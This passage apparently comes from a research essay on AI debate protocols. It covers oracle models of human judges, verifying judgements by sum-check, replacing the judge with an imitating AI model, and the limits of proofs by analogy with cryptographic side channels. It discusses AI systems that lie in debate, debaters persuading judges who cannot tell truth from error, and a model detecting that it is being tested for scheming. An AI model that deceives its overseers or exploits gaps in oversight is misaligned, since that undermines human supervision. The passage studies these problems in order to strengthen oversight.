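A lawyer may be able to explain part of her judgement. For example, she might approve a clause if the notice period is at least 30 days and the clause is fair. The first condition is mechanical, and only fairness requires judgement. In the terms of the theory, she has replaced one large oracle with a short plan and a smaller oracle. Her explanation could fit a model that UK AISI proposes studying for AI systems, "small circuits on top of heuristic functions", in which researchers understand the overall structure but some of the parts remain opaque.

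The algebra that failed for a black box works if the smaller oracle is small enough to tabulate in full. Suppose the judge's view of whether a clause is fair depends on just ten yes-or-no features that a program can read off the text. At a minute each, she can judge all 1,024 combinations in about 17 hours. The verifier can then use her complete table to calculate her polynomial's value at points such as (10, 7), so a single prover can use sum-check. With 20 features, the table would take her two years of nonstop work. If a person has to judge whether a clause has a feature, the query must include the long text again, so the original problem remains.

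So partial access can restore a method that oracles rule out, but only when what remains opaque depends on very little.

Few legal or scientific judgements are likely to be that simple. Reasons may be more useful for correcting the judge than for replacing her. If a rater rejects study 57 because it "has no control group", B can see the mistake and reply that each student served as their own comparison. With only a verdict, B wouldn't know what to answer. A protocol could let the judge state her reason and each debater reply once before she gives a second verdict. However, this would give debaters another chance to persuade people who apparently can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

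### An AI model in the judge's place

Replacing the judge with an AI model that imitates her makes the methods that need a known circuit usable again, because anyone with the model's weights can list every calculation it performs. If one verdict takes a circuit of s = 10¹⁵ gates, a verifier can settle a dispute about it by reading log₂(s) + 3 bits, which rounds up to 53. But a debater must first write down the value of every gate, which takes about 125 terabytes.

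Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed opaque judges, such as large language models, among their open problems in 2026. But a judge can point to a faulty gate using only a list of the gates, without understanding what they do. The obstacle therefore seems to be missing access to the weights, or the work of writing out every gate, rather than the difficulty of interpreting neural networks.

The model's verdicts may still differ from the judge's. *Position* (2026), which argues for building AI systems to reason as people do, cites research showing that even the best neural networks work at different levels of abstraction from human reasoning. As an example of a mistake unlike a human's, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests that an AI agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

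Comparing the model with the judge on a random sample gives only limited assurance that they agree. To be 99% sure that they disagree on fewer than one question in 10,000, researchers need about 46,000 human answers, all matching the model's. Even then, the result applies only to questions like those in the sample, and a debater will look for questions on which the model and the judge disagree.

*Position* recommends starting with narrow uses, where a model has fewer features of human decisions to learn. This makes sense for the theory too, because a complete table could capture a narrow judgement that depends on few features.

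### The case for assuming nothing

Theorists who use the oracle have a good reason not to wait for a better model of people. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) describes a workshop where the barrier participants named most often was insufficient theory of human–AI interaction. A protocol that works for every oracle doesn't need such a theory, so it will remain valid when psychologists revise theirs.

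*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the aim to that of cryptography, where designers prove that a system is secure under stated assumptions and want the proof to match the system's behaviour in practice. On this view, the protocol deals with AI systems that lie and leaves the quality of the judge's answers to other research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes the same division, listing good human input as a requirement separate from debate. Irving, who helped introduce the oracle model, also co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem*, which calls for a research programme on human supervision, so using an oracle in a proof evidently doesn't commit anyone to thinking that people resemble one.

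The cryptographic comparison also shows where the defence is weak. Attackers have extracted secret keys from devices running provably secure schemes by measuring how long each calculation took, because the proofs didn't account for timing. Proofs about oversight could leave out persuasion and context in the same way. If the plan fixes every word the judge reads, as it nearly does for study 57, researchers can study the protocol and the judge separately. But when an AI system writes what she reads, the quality of her answers depends on the protocol, and a guarantee that holds for every oracle doesn't cover the system's effect on her.
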